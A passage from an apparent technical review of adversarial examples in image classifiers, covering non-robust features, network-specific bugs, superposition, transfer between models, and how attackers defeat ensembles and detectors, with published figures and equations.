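The second experiment took the opposite approach and removed fragile patterns from the data. If those patterns cause the vulnerability, ordinary training on the altered data should produce a more robust network.

Nobody can list the fragile patterns in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to select what to keep. A network computes its final scores from a list of numbers in the layer just before them. For each training picture, they started from another training picture chosen at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, until the adversarially trained network produced nearly the same list for it as for the original. They gave the result the original's label. Patterns that don't affect the network's list come from the random starting picture, so they have no connection with the label. This assumes that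 the adjustment leaves those patterns unchanged, which the method can't guarantee.

They then trained a new network on the filtered pictures in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training method and pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
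|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, pictures filtered through the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures filtered through an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the pictures raised robust accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget from about 4% to 48%. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, lowered this by no more than two points. The resulting robustness is well below what adversarial training achieves, and the gain shrinks quickly as the budget grows.

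Later work has found non-robust features outside CIFAR-10. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical images. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, reversed adversarial training so that it rewards non-robust features, and obtained accurate face classifiers from which an attacker could rarely reconstruct a recognizable face. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' mistakes to non-robust features.

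### Errors that belong to one network

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with patterns in the data. He trained one network to attack and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. His attack looked for a perturbation that would make the target network f output a chosen wrong class t while the other networks, written f_i, kept giving the correct class y. It did so by lowering

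$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right],$$

where L is the usual loss. With the standard budget of 8/255 the attack succeeded on the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary PGD. But only 0.8% of the altered pictures pushed a newly trained eleventh network into the chosen class, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. The new network had played no part in the attack, so the altered pictures exploited quirks of the target network alone.

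He then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these pictures. A network trained on them scored 2.5% on the true test labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, so it had learned only the visible content. A network trained on ordinary PGD pictures scored 23.7% and 40.4%. It too learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations, unlike in the original experiment, which suggests that the result depends on how the perturbations are made.

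His other example contains no fragile pattern. Each picture is all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9. But when he trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but lost its robustness later as it bent its decision boundary to fit the wrong labels.

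In a reply printed with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so fixing the quirks of individual networks would not end the problem. They also said the result supported their view, since the examples that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing about real photographs. Nakkiran's pictures fit the trend in their earlier experiment, in which they trained five kinds of network on the shifted-label pictures and found that the kinds that learned most were also the ones that the original adversarial examples fooled most often.

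Both kinds of error exist, and in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each occurs. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and measured how far each altered picture moved the copies' average scores. They divided this by the typical difference in scores between unaltered pictures of the two classes involved. A result near 1 means the alteration moved the scores about as much as a real change of class would, and a result near 0 means the scores barely moved, which the group takes as a sign of a bug.

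On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the mix of bugs and shared features depended strongly on the perturbation budget. Among attacks that succeeded, 64.3% scored below 0.10 at a budget of 1/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and only 0.2% at the usual 8/255. Exploiting a bug seems to take a smaller perturbation, while a somewhat larger one can reach the shared features, and the gradient tends to lead there. For an adversarially trained network, 36.6% of successful attacks still scored below 0.10 at 8/255, although far fewer attacks succeeded. A low score means that the copies would nearly always have kept the right answer, but a higher score doesn't prove that they were wrong, because scores can change a good deal before the top label does.

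Two other results support treating bugs as a separate weakness. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes to altered pictures. Ordinary PGD pictures kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the pictures made by Nakkiran's method went back to the original label. They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights around which the loss changes slowly. At a budget of 1/255, it cut the share of scores below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the shared features harder to move, which took an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

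### Other kinds of training

The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues all used supervised training, in which the network learns from labeled pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether non-robust features would still help under three training methods that don't use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture. In masked image modeling, it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it removes added noise. The researchers trained each method on pictures with only robust or only non-robust features, fitted a simple linear classifier to what the network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on natural pictures.

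The worst ratio across the three methods and supervised training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network showed the reverse pattern, with 60.0% accuracy under contrastive training and 18.7% under supervised training. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training rather than real features of the pictures.

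The low ratios may overstate the case. In the non-robust collection, each picture is a random training photograph with a perturbation no longer than 0.5, labeled to match the perturbation. A method trained without labels will mostly learn the visible content, which is unrelated to the labels, and will probably retain little of the faint perturbation. Its failure could mean that the patterns are faint rather than uninformative. The definition also requires only that a feature correlate with the label, and the result does not rule out that correlation.

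When one network is used to check another, it matters whether adversarial examples transfer between them. They transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks of the same design that had learned in different ways. The poor transfer depended partly on the attacker's choice of loss. An attack aimed at the standard contrastive loss lowered a supervised classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, while one using a simpler loss that only pushed the network's output away from its original value lowered it to 33.2%.

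Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses, to test networks trained on the filtered pictures. Supervised networks kept only 12.4% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and networks trained by the other methods did worse. They inferred that the data can't be the only source of the vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues saw a similar shortfall but explained it differently. Their new network had 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used as the filter. Most successful attacks on the new network also changed the predictions of its copies, so they were exploiting shared features and not bugs. When the group used the new network as a filter, the pictures looked like those from an ordinary network. They took this to mean that robust features are built from fragile ones, and that a network trained in the ordinary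 way on filtered pictures goes back to using the fragile parts.

### More features than there is room for

If features depend on how a network processes a picture, the way the network stores them may be part of the cause of adversarial examples. A layer with n neurons turns each picture into n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that each feature a layer represents, such as "striped" or "has wheels", corresponds to a direction in that space. At most n directions can all be at right angles to each other. But most features are absent from most pictures, so a layer can store many more than n features by using directions that overlap a little. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which one active feature also slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

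Suppose 200 features each overlap the "cat" direction by 0.05. A natural picture might activate three of them at full strength and add 0.15 to the cat reading, which the network can cancel by subtracting a small constant. An attacker who raises all 200 by only 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real cat would. As in the linear classifier, many small effects add up, but here they come from stored features instead of pixels.

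Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy models introduced by Elhage and colleagues (2022). Each model is trained to reconstruct 100 input features after passing them through 20 hidden units. Models store more features when each feature appears less often, so Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared. They trained 30 models, with feature frequencies ranging from 100% to 10%, and attacked them with perturbations one tenth as long as a typical input. The more features a model stored per hidden unit, the more the attack damaged its reconstructions, except that vulnerability dipped where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they trained models adversarially, the number of features per hidden unit fell. In the networks they compared, average interference was about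 twice as high without adversarial training.

A reconstruction error isn't a wrong label, however. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a toy classifier in which each input lists pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The experimenter can therefore recompute the correct answer after any perturbation and tell a real error from a real change of class. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With a narrower layer, errors appeared, and mathematics predicted the best perturbation for turning class j into class k:

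$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

W_e is the matrix that maps the input into the hidden layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads off the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

The same toy model may explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks tend to arrange features that often appear together in directions where they interfere less. When the features appeared independently, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the features raised the rate to 33%. When one overall pattern governed which features appeared together, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

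The evidence from real image networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores. They then checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target. With two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the network had only 58.7% clean accuracy. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16 and clean accuracy rose to 89.3%. Overlap in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions for its classes. Features may overlap more in earlier layers, but measuring that requires first identifying the features those layers store. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

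Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18, a common image network, using sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed adversarially trained versions of the network more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the number of active dictionary features in the last block from about 126 to 351 per picture. Both results fit the superposition account, but the better reconstruction would also follow from the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, and less superposition would be a result of robustness rather than its cause.

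### What a second network would catch

Suppose an operator checks every picture with a second network, and an attacker has crafted a picture using only the first. If the error is a bug, the second network should classify the picture correctly, even if it has the same design and training pictures and differs only in its starting weights. If the error comes from non-robust features, the second network should repeat it whenever it has learned the same patterns, and a different design will help little. A better checker would be a network that doesn't use those patterns, such as an adversarially trained network or one trained with a different kind of objective. If the error comes from superposition, the second network should repeat it to the extent that its features overlap in the same way. That overlap depends on the data and on how tightly the network has to pack its features.

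The non-robust-feature and superposition accounts are hard to tell apart for networks that people actually train. Stevinson and colleagues found that image transformers with different starting weights developed similar overlaps between classes, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10. Under the superposition account, such networks should therefore share errors too. The score that Crawford and colleagues used to separate bugs from features can't show whether the shared errors come from patterns in the photographs or from similar packing, since either would move the copies.

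The shifted-label experiment doesn't settle the question either, because a new network could also learn from perturbations that encode interfering combinations of useful features, as Gorton and Lewis suggest they do. A more informative version would use the same altered pictures to train a network with plenty of room for its features. That network should learn from them as well as a crowded one does if the perturbations contain patterns that occur in real photographs, and much less if they only reflect how the network that produced them packed its features.

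The most direct test would keep the photographs fixed and vary how tightly networks pack their features. If superposition causes the vulnerability, robust accuracy should rise as features are packed less tightly. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network with ample room for its features should stay vulnerable, because the fragile patterns still improve its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues instead filtered the pictures and kept the training method the same, and robustness rose. That favors an explanation in the data, though filtering may also have left the network fewer features to pack. Researchers can set the degree of superposition in toy models, but Gorton and Lewis report that they had no way to do so in a real image network.

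## How one model's error fools another

A second network helps only on images where it doesn't repeat the first network's mistake. Researchers measure how often mistakes repeat with the transfer rate, the share of adversarial examples crafted on one network (the surrogate) that also fool another (the target). Published transfer rates range from 0% to 100%.

Transfer rates vary partly because attacks define success differently. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. The rate also depends on the perturbation budget, how similar the two networks are, and whether either has had adversarial training.

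### Errors in common

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), an early attempt to explain transfer, measured how much the regions where two networks make errors overlap. It counted how many mutually perpendicular directions lead from one picture to an error. Suppose a misclassification requires only a fraction α of the rise in loss that a step straight along the gradient would produce. A step of the same length in another direction then needs a cosine of at least α with the gradient to cause an error. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of these directions can qualify. If 15% of the full rise is enough, up to 44 can.

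"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" counts the orthogonal directions in which a perturbation of ℓ2 length 5 makes a network misclassify an MNIST digit. For two small networks without convolutions, an average of 44 directions per digit fooled the surrogate, the network used to find them, and 25 of those also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, about 15 directions per digit fooled the surrogate, and only about two of those also fooled the target.

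They also measured how far apart the networks' boundaries were. Moving from a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached the surrogate's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 from it. An attacker who moves a distance of 5 therefore crosses both boundaries. Adversarial training of the target widened the gap to 0.63, still far too little to stop the attack.

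Some shared errors came directly from the data. On classifiers that tell 3s from 7s, Tramèr's group moved each image a distance of 4 toward the average image of the other digit, without using any model's gradient. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one.

The same group built a case in which transfer fails. They changed two center pixels to have opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. A linear classifier can't use this clue, but a quadratic one can because it can multiply pixel values. Before the change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two classifiers. Afterward, both were still easy to fool, but neither classifier's adversarial examples fooled the other, and an attacker had to combine two perturbations to fool both. Two models can therefore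 both be vulnerable without sharing errors, although this example is artificial.

### Same behavior, different internals

An operator might hope that a second network is safer if it works differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, analyzed an extreme case of this. Their model network turns a picture x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and computes its score as a weighted sum, w·φ(x). Another network scrambles the internal numbers with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its weights to compensate:

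$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top}w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

The two networks give the same score to every picture, altered or not, so any change to the pixels affects both scores equally.

The result is different if the attacker can add a perturbation δ directly to the internal numbers. The original network's score then changes by w·δ and the other network's by w·(Qδ). Suppose Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging choice against the original network. The ratio of the other network's damage to the original's is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This ratio averages zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)). With H = 512 internal numbers, the typical size is 3.5%, and the chance that the other network's damage is even a quarter of the original's is below one in four million.

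The statement about pixels is true almost by definition, but it matters for a second check because the checking network receives the picture, not the first network's internal numbers. A different internal design therefore protects the operator only if it changes the labels the network gives to pictures. Real networks never compute exactly the same function, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they differ by more than a rotation.

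One experiment used ten ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. A single pixel perturbation, optimized to push 20 pictures of one class into a chosen other class, fooled the networks that had not been attacked about as often as the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Attacking up to seven networks at once did not improve transfer. Perturbations applied to an internal layer mostly failed on the other networks, though some transferred when applied to an early layer.

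These networks had the same design and training images, which makes transfer more likely. The perturbations were also large, with a smallest ℓ∞ bound of 0.25. That is eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the researchers first divided the values by their standard deviation, as is common, the bound is still well above the usual budget.

### Four architectures at two budgets

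Networks for photographs come in more varied designs, and experiments on them show lower transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, describes a common test in which the attacker crafts examples on a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, from 1,000 pictures similar to those in ImageNet. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that such tests often use untargeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. This is twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

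Wang and colleagues compared that budget with 4/255 on four designs. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks, while ViT-B and Swin-B are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate. Each design came in an ordinary and a robust version. They used 500 pictures that every compared network labeled correctly, so mistakes the target would have made anyway did not count as transfer.

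The two main attacks were plain PGD with ten steps and OPS, the strongest of six methods designed for transfer. OPS works on transformed inputs, so the perturbation depends less on the details of one surrogate model.

| Surrogate | Target | Attack | Transfer at 16/255 | Transfer at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Three other ordinary networks | PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Three other ordinary networks | OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% |
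| Robust Swin-B | Four ordinary networks | PGD | 78.5% | not reported |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | PGD | not reported | 0.4% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | PGD | not reported | 5.6% |
| Each robust network | The other robust networks | PGD | 37.2% | 5.8% |

Direct PGD attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on every picture at both budgets, but a different ordinary network would have caught about 94% of those examples at the larger budget and 97% at the smaller one. Plain PGD evidently finds many errors that only the attacked network makes.

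But an attacker can do much better even without access to the target. OPS raised the rate at 16/255 from 6.2% to 71.9% with the same surrogate, and to 95.5% with an ordinary ConvNeXt-B. The operator's protection against an unknown attacker therefore depends on how well the best transfer method works, not on how well PGD works. At 4/255, that method still failed on about six pictures in seven.

### Why a large budget exaggerates shared errors

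A large perturbation limit can hide differences between two networks' decision boundaries. In Tramèr's measurements, a perturbation slightly longer than 1.64 would typically cross only the surrogate's boundary, while one longer than about 2 would typically cross both. With a limit of 5, attacks would transfer nearly every time despite this gap.

A length of 5 is also large compared with the differences between digits. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) reports an ℓ2 distance of only 2.83 between the closest pair of digits from different classes, a 4 and a 9. The same lecture reprints an early ImageNet experiment by Liu and colleagues, who crafted untargeted examples on four networks at once and tested them on a fifth, whose accuracy fell to between 0% and 6%. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 17 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is larger than a 16/255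 budget allows.

Wang and colleagues also argue that large perturbations damage the visible content of a picture, so that many networks fail even if they share no particular weakness. They suspect this partly because the transfer rate was 78.5% from the robust Swin-B but 6.2% from the ordinary ResNet-50 under the same attack and budget. Since both perturbations had the same limit, size alone doesn't explain the gap. The perturbations from the robust surrogate probably changed patterns that all the networks use. Whether the results count as shared errors depends on how clearly people could still recognize the object, which a transfer rate doesn't measure.

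Untargeted transfer rates also overstate the danger when an operator compares the labels from two networks. If the first network calls a panda a gibbon and the second calls it a sloth, the attack usually counts as a transfer, but the disagreement would alert the operator. When Wang's group counted only transfers that produced a label chosen in advance, PGD from the ResNet-50 never transferred, even at 16/255. OPS transferred 11.7% of the time at 16/255 and 0.3% at 4/255.

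These targeted rates may understate the operator's risk, because two networks can also agree on a wrong label that the attacker did not choose. The rates may also be low because the attacks were short. Wang and colleagues list ten steps for targeted attacks on classifiers, while the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability* uses 300.

A larger budget doesn't always increase transfer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested networks for medical images with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, and transfer stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for vision transformers. This could happen if even the smallest budget moved most pictures well past both networks' boundaries, or if some of the attacks never used the whole budget. The low rates that Wang's group found at 4/255 on photographs therefore don't carry over to every kind of picture.

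### Whether robust training makes networks err alike

Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks share weaknesses because their training pushes them toward the same patterns. But the transfer rates they measured between robust networks at 4/255 are low, from 1.4% to 13.6%, averaging 5.8%. The rates are low partly because robust networks make fewer errors of any kind under attack. Direct PGD attacks fooled the four robust networks on 14.2% to 42.0% of pictures. Wang and colleagues found much higher transfer rates between defenses that clean a picture before classifying it.

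To allow for this, the group divided each transfer rate by the rate at which a direct attack fools the same target. The result averages about 18% over the twelve pairs of robust networks. For ordinary networks, which direct attacks fool almost every time, it is about 3% for PGD attacks transferred from the ResNet-50. Robust networks have fewer errors, but an attack on another robust network exposes a larger share of them.

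An operator wants to know how often the second network repeats an error that the attacker has already caused in the first. Wang's figures give an upper limit on this. PGD fooled the robust ViT-B on 42.0% of pictures, and the same perturbations fooled the robust ConvNeXt-B on 1.6%, so ConvNeXt-B repeated at most 4% of ViT-B's errors. When PGD attacked ConvNeXt-B instead, it fooled that network on 14.2% of pictures, and the same perturbations fooled ViT-B on 7.4%, so ViT-B may have repeated up to 52% of ConvNeXt-B's errors. The order matters because ConvNeXt-B is harder to fool, and a perturbation that fools it is more likely to fool other networks.

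The group also compared which pixel values each network is sensitive to. They marked each value as 0 if the loss gradient there was no larger than 10⁻⁵ in size, and otherwise as +1 or −1 to match the gradient's sign. The resulting maps had a similarity near zero for two ordinary networks, or for one ordinary and one robust network. Maps of robust networks resembled each other, even across architectures, and their nonzero values clustered on the object in the picture. These results support the group's explanation, although the transfer rates show that networks with similar maps still don't share most errors.

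At the small budget, OPS, an attack method made for transfer, succeeded less often between robust networks (5.9% on average) than from the ordinary ResNet-50 to other ordinary networks (14.3%).

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained robust versions of 36 ImageNet architectures. They crafted adversarial examples on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and a robust version of each. Their attack, momentum integrated gradients, averages gradients over versions of the picture that range from black to full brightness. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

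| Surrogates | Targets | Clean accuracy of targets | Accuracy under attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |

Awad and colleagues conclude that robust networks are especially good at fooling one another. The robust targets' accuracy of 13.2% partly reflects their lower starting accuracy. Attacks made with robust surrogates lower accuracy by about the same amount for robust targets (51 percentage points) and ordinary ones (52 points). The advantage of robust surrogates over ordinary ones is clearer, since it holds for both kinds of target.

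The robust networks in this experiment had only weak protection because Awad's group trained them with a budget of 2/255, one eighth of the budget in the transfer test. PGD with a budget of 5/255 cut their accuracy to between 3% and 13%. The transfer test therefore shows how these networks behave far outside the range they were trained for. For Wang's robust networks, average PGD transfer similarly rose from 5.8% at 4/255 to 37.2% at 16/255.

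Awad and colleagues attribute the strength of robust surrogates to the image features these networks rely on. In an ostrich photograph, a robust DenseNet121 gave most weight to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version gave weight to feather texture and patches of background. A perturbation that attacks the bird's shape should affect any network that recognizes ostriches by shape, whereas one that attacks a fine texture may affect only a few. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that adversarial training discourages networks from using fragile patterns, but a few example pictures can't establish how general it is.

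Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested a broader hypothesis by Jones and colleagues, that robust networks trained for the same task are nearly interchangeable. On ordinary photographs, robust networks agreed on labels less often as their robustness rose. On images filtered through one robust network to keep mainly the patterns it responds to, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, agreement rose with robustness for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

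More robust networks also had more similar internal responses to ordinary ImageNet photographs, but this pattern was not consistent on CIFAR-10 or on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. To find where the different labels came from, Klabunde and colleagues replaced the last layer of the most robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained one. The new versions agreed with each other more often than the originals did, even though they were less accurate on unaltered images. Robust networks therefore seem to extract similar patterns from a picture but turn them into labels somewhat differently.

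This study did not measure the transfer of adversarial examples, so it can't show how often two robust networks make the same mistake under attack. Its results are compatible with the transfer experiments, though. Perturbing visible patterns that robust networks share can affect many of them, while differences in the last layer may let one network classify a picture correctly when another doesn't. Two robust networks will also disagree more often on unaltered pictures, so an operator who treats every disagreement as a warning will get more false alarms.

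### Related designs and copied models

Awad's results for individual pairs show how much architecture can matter at the same budget. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary DenseNet121 cut the accuracy of its larger relative DenseNet201 to 8.5%, but that of the transformer ViT-B/16 only to 53.1%. The pattern was similar when all the networks were robust. Examples made on ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, cut the accuracy of ViT-B/16 to 6.9%, but that of the convolutional EfficientNet-B7 only to 27.8%. A checker from the same family as the first model will probably repeat more of its errors than one from a different family.

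Adversarial examples do not always transfer between networks with similar architectures, however, as the two versions of ResNet-50 in Wang's experiment show. A robust ResNet-50 correctly labeled 99.6% of the pictures after a PGD attack at 4/255 on an ordinary ResNet-50. In the same test, an ordinary network of a different design caught 97.2% of PGD examples, so for this attack the change in training helped at least as much as the change in architecture.

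Attacks can transfer much more often between robust networks that share an origin than between separately trained classifiers. Wang's group also tested systems that answer questions about pictures, using robust image encoders of the same design. Researchers had made some of these encoders, including FARE and SimCLIP, by further training the image-text model CLIP. Attacks built on FARE succeeded on 13.8% of pictures against FARE itself and 11.6% against SimCLIP. Attacks built directly on SimCLIP succeeded against it on 12.8%, so those built on FARE were nearly as effective.

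Transfer rates between fixed pairs of models also leave out attackers who train their own surrogate. Goodfellow points out that an attacker who can submit pictures to the target can train a surrogate to imitate its answers, and that transfer improves as the imitation gets closer. If the surrogate computes the same function as the target, the same pixel perturbations fool both, as in Gupta's proof. If the operator's second model answers outside queries, a low transfer rate measured on public networks is therefore a poor guide to how long its errors will stay separate from the first model's.

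## Votes among several models

An attacker who knows every member of an ensemble can search for one perturbation that fools them all. This search can succeed even when perturbations made for one member almost never fool another, so low transfer rates don't make a vote safe.

PGD needs only a small change to attack an ensemble. The attacker adds up the members' losses, or computes the loss of their averaged scores, and follows the gradient of the result. These steps are not in the best direction for any one member, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation than for a single network. How much larger depends on the angles between the members' gradients.

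### The cost of fooling several models at once

For linear models, we can calculate exactly how large a perturbation must be to fool the vote. The calculation is only an illustration, because the gradients of real networks change as the input changes.

Suppose k linear classifiers all label a picture correctly, and each has its boundary at ℓ2 distance m from the picture. Let u_i be the unit vector pointing from the picture straight to model i's boundary, and suppose any two of these vectors have the same cosine c. A perturbation δ fools model i if it moves the picture at least m in direction u_i, meaning u_i · δ ≥ m.

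If δ fools all k models, adding up these conditions gives s · δ ≥ km, where s is the sum of the directions. The squared length of s is k + k(k−1)c, because it contains k products of a direction with itself and k(k−1) products of two different ones. Since s · δ can't exceed the length of s times the length of δ, the perturbation must have length at least km/‖s‖. A step of exactly that length along s fools every model, so the shortest perturbation that works has length

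$$\|\delta\| = m\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}.$$

| Cosine between gradients | 4 models | 16 models | 100 models | Any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 2.0 m | 4.0 m | 10.0 m | no limit |
| 0.05 | 1.9 m | 3.0 m | 4.1 m | below 4.5 m |
| 0.25 | 1.5 m | 1.8 m | 2.0 m | below 2 m |

Let m be the size of the perturbation needed to fool one model, and c the cosine between the gradients of any two models. For any c above zero, the perturbation needed to fool the ensemble never exceeds m/√c, however many models the operator adds. If m is a tenth of the attacker's budget, the operator needs 100 models with a cosine of zero to raise the required perturbation to the full budget. With a cosine of 0.01, no number of models is enough.

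The same setup shows why a low transfer rate is poor protection. If c = 0.05 and the budget is 10m, an attacker who uses the whole budget against one model moves the picture only 0.5m toward any other model's boundary, so the transfer rate is zero. Yet one perturbation shorter than 4.5m fools every model at once. Wang and colleagues found similarities near zero between the gradient signs of ordinary networks, but a cosine of 0.05 would also count as near zero.

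The formula gives the size of the perturbation needed to fool every member, or to change the average score if the members' gradients are equally long. A majority vote can be beaten with a smaller perturbation. With 16 unrelated models, the attacker has to fool only nine, which takes a perturbation of size 3m instead of 4m. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the perturbation grows by about the same factor if the gradients' entries behave like normally distributed random numbers with correlation c between models.

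### Weak defenses in combination

In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each.

One ensemble combined 21 classifiers for MNIST digits, with one generalist that covered all ten digits and 20 specialists that each covered only some. If the generalist and every specialist that covered a digit predicted that digit, the system averaged their scores. Otherwise it averaged the scores of all 21 classifiers, which gave a low confidence that the operator could treat as a warning. The designers assumed that no perturbation would fool all the relevant classifiers at once.

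He and colleagues chose a wrong digit y* at random for each picture and searched for an altered picture x′ that minimized

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} J\left(F_j(x'),\, y^*\right).$$

The sum runs over the classifiers F_j that can output y*, J is a penalty for any output other than y*, and λ sets the weight of the penalties relative to the size of the change. The search succeeded on every picture, with a confidence above the average for unaltered digits. The perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 3.87, compared with 3.65 for a single classifier fooled at a similar confidence.

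Each target digit had ten specialists that knew it, so with the generalist the attack had to fool 11 classifiers. In the linear illustration, if their gradients had been unrelated, the perturbation would have been 3.3 times as long as for a single classifier. It was actually 6% longer, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88 between gradients. The perturbations were longer than the gap between the closest 4 and 9 in MNIST, so the informative part of the result is the comparison with a single classifier. By that measure, the 20 specialists added very little.

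Another combination used three detectors on CIFAR-10, each designed by a different group to recognize adversarial examples. The system rejected a picture if any detector flagged it. Two of the detectors were trained networks, and perturbations made to get past one of them got past the other only 43% or 51% of the time. To attack all three together, He and colleagues added an eleventh class, "adversarial", that scored highest whenever any detector flagged the picture. They then searched for a picture that got a wrong label among the original ten.

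The average perturbation grew from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, still too small for people to notice. The authors suggest that transfer between detectors made the attack easier. But the joint search doesn't depend on transfer, because it accounts for every detector at each step. For comparison with the illustration above, 0.11 is about a fifth of the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and a sixteenth of the longest change that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows.

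The remaining combination compared a classifier's scores on the original picture, a version with fewer colors and a smoothed version. On MNIST, fooling it took perturbations with an average length of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for color reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, it took 0.601, less than the 0.945 for color reduction alone. A picture that passes the combined check has to get similar scores in all three versions, so adding a check should not make the attack easier. The search against color reduction alone probably missed shorter perturbations, which would mean the 0.945 overstated that defense.

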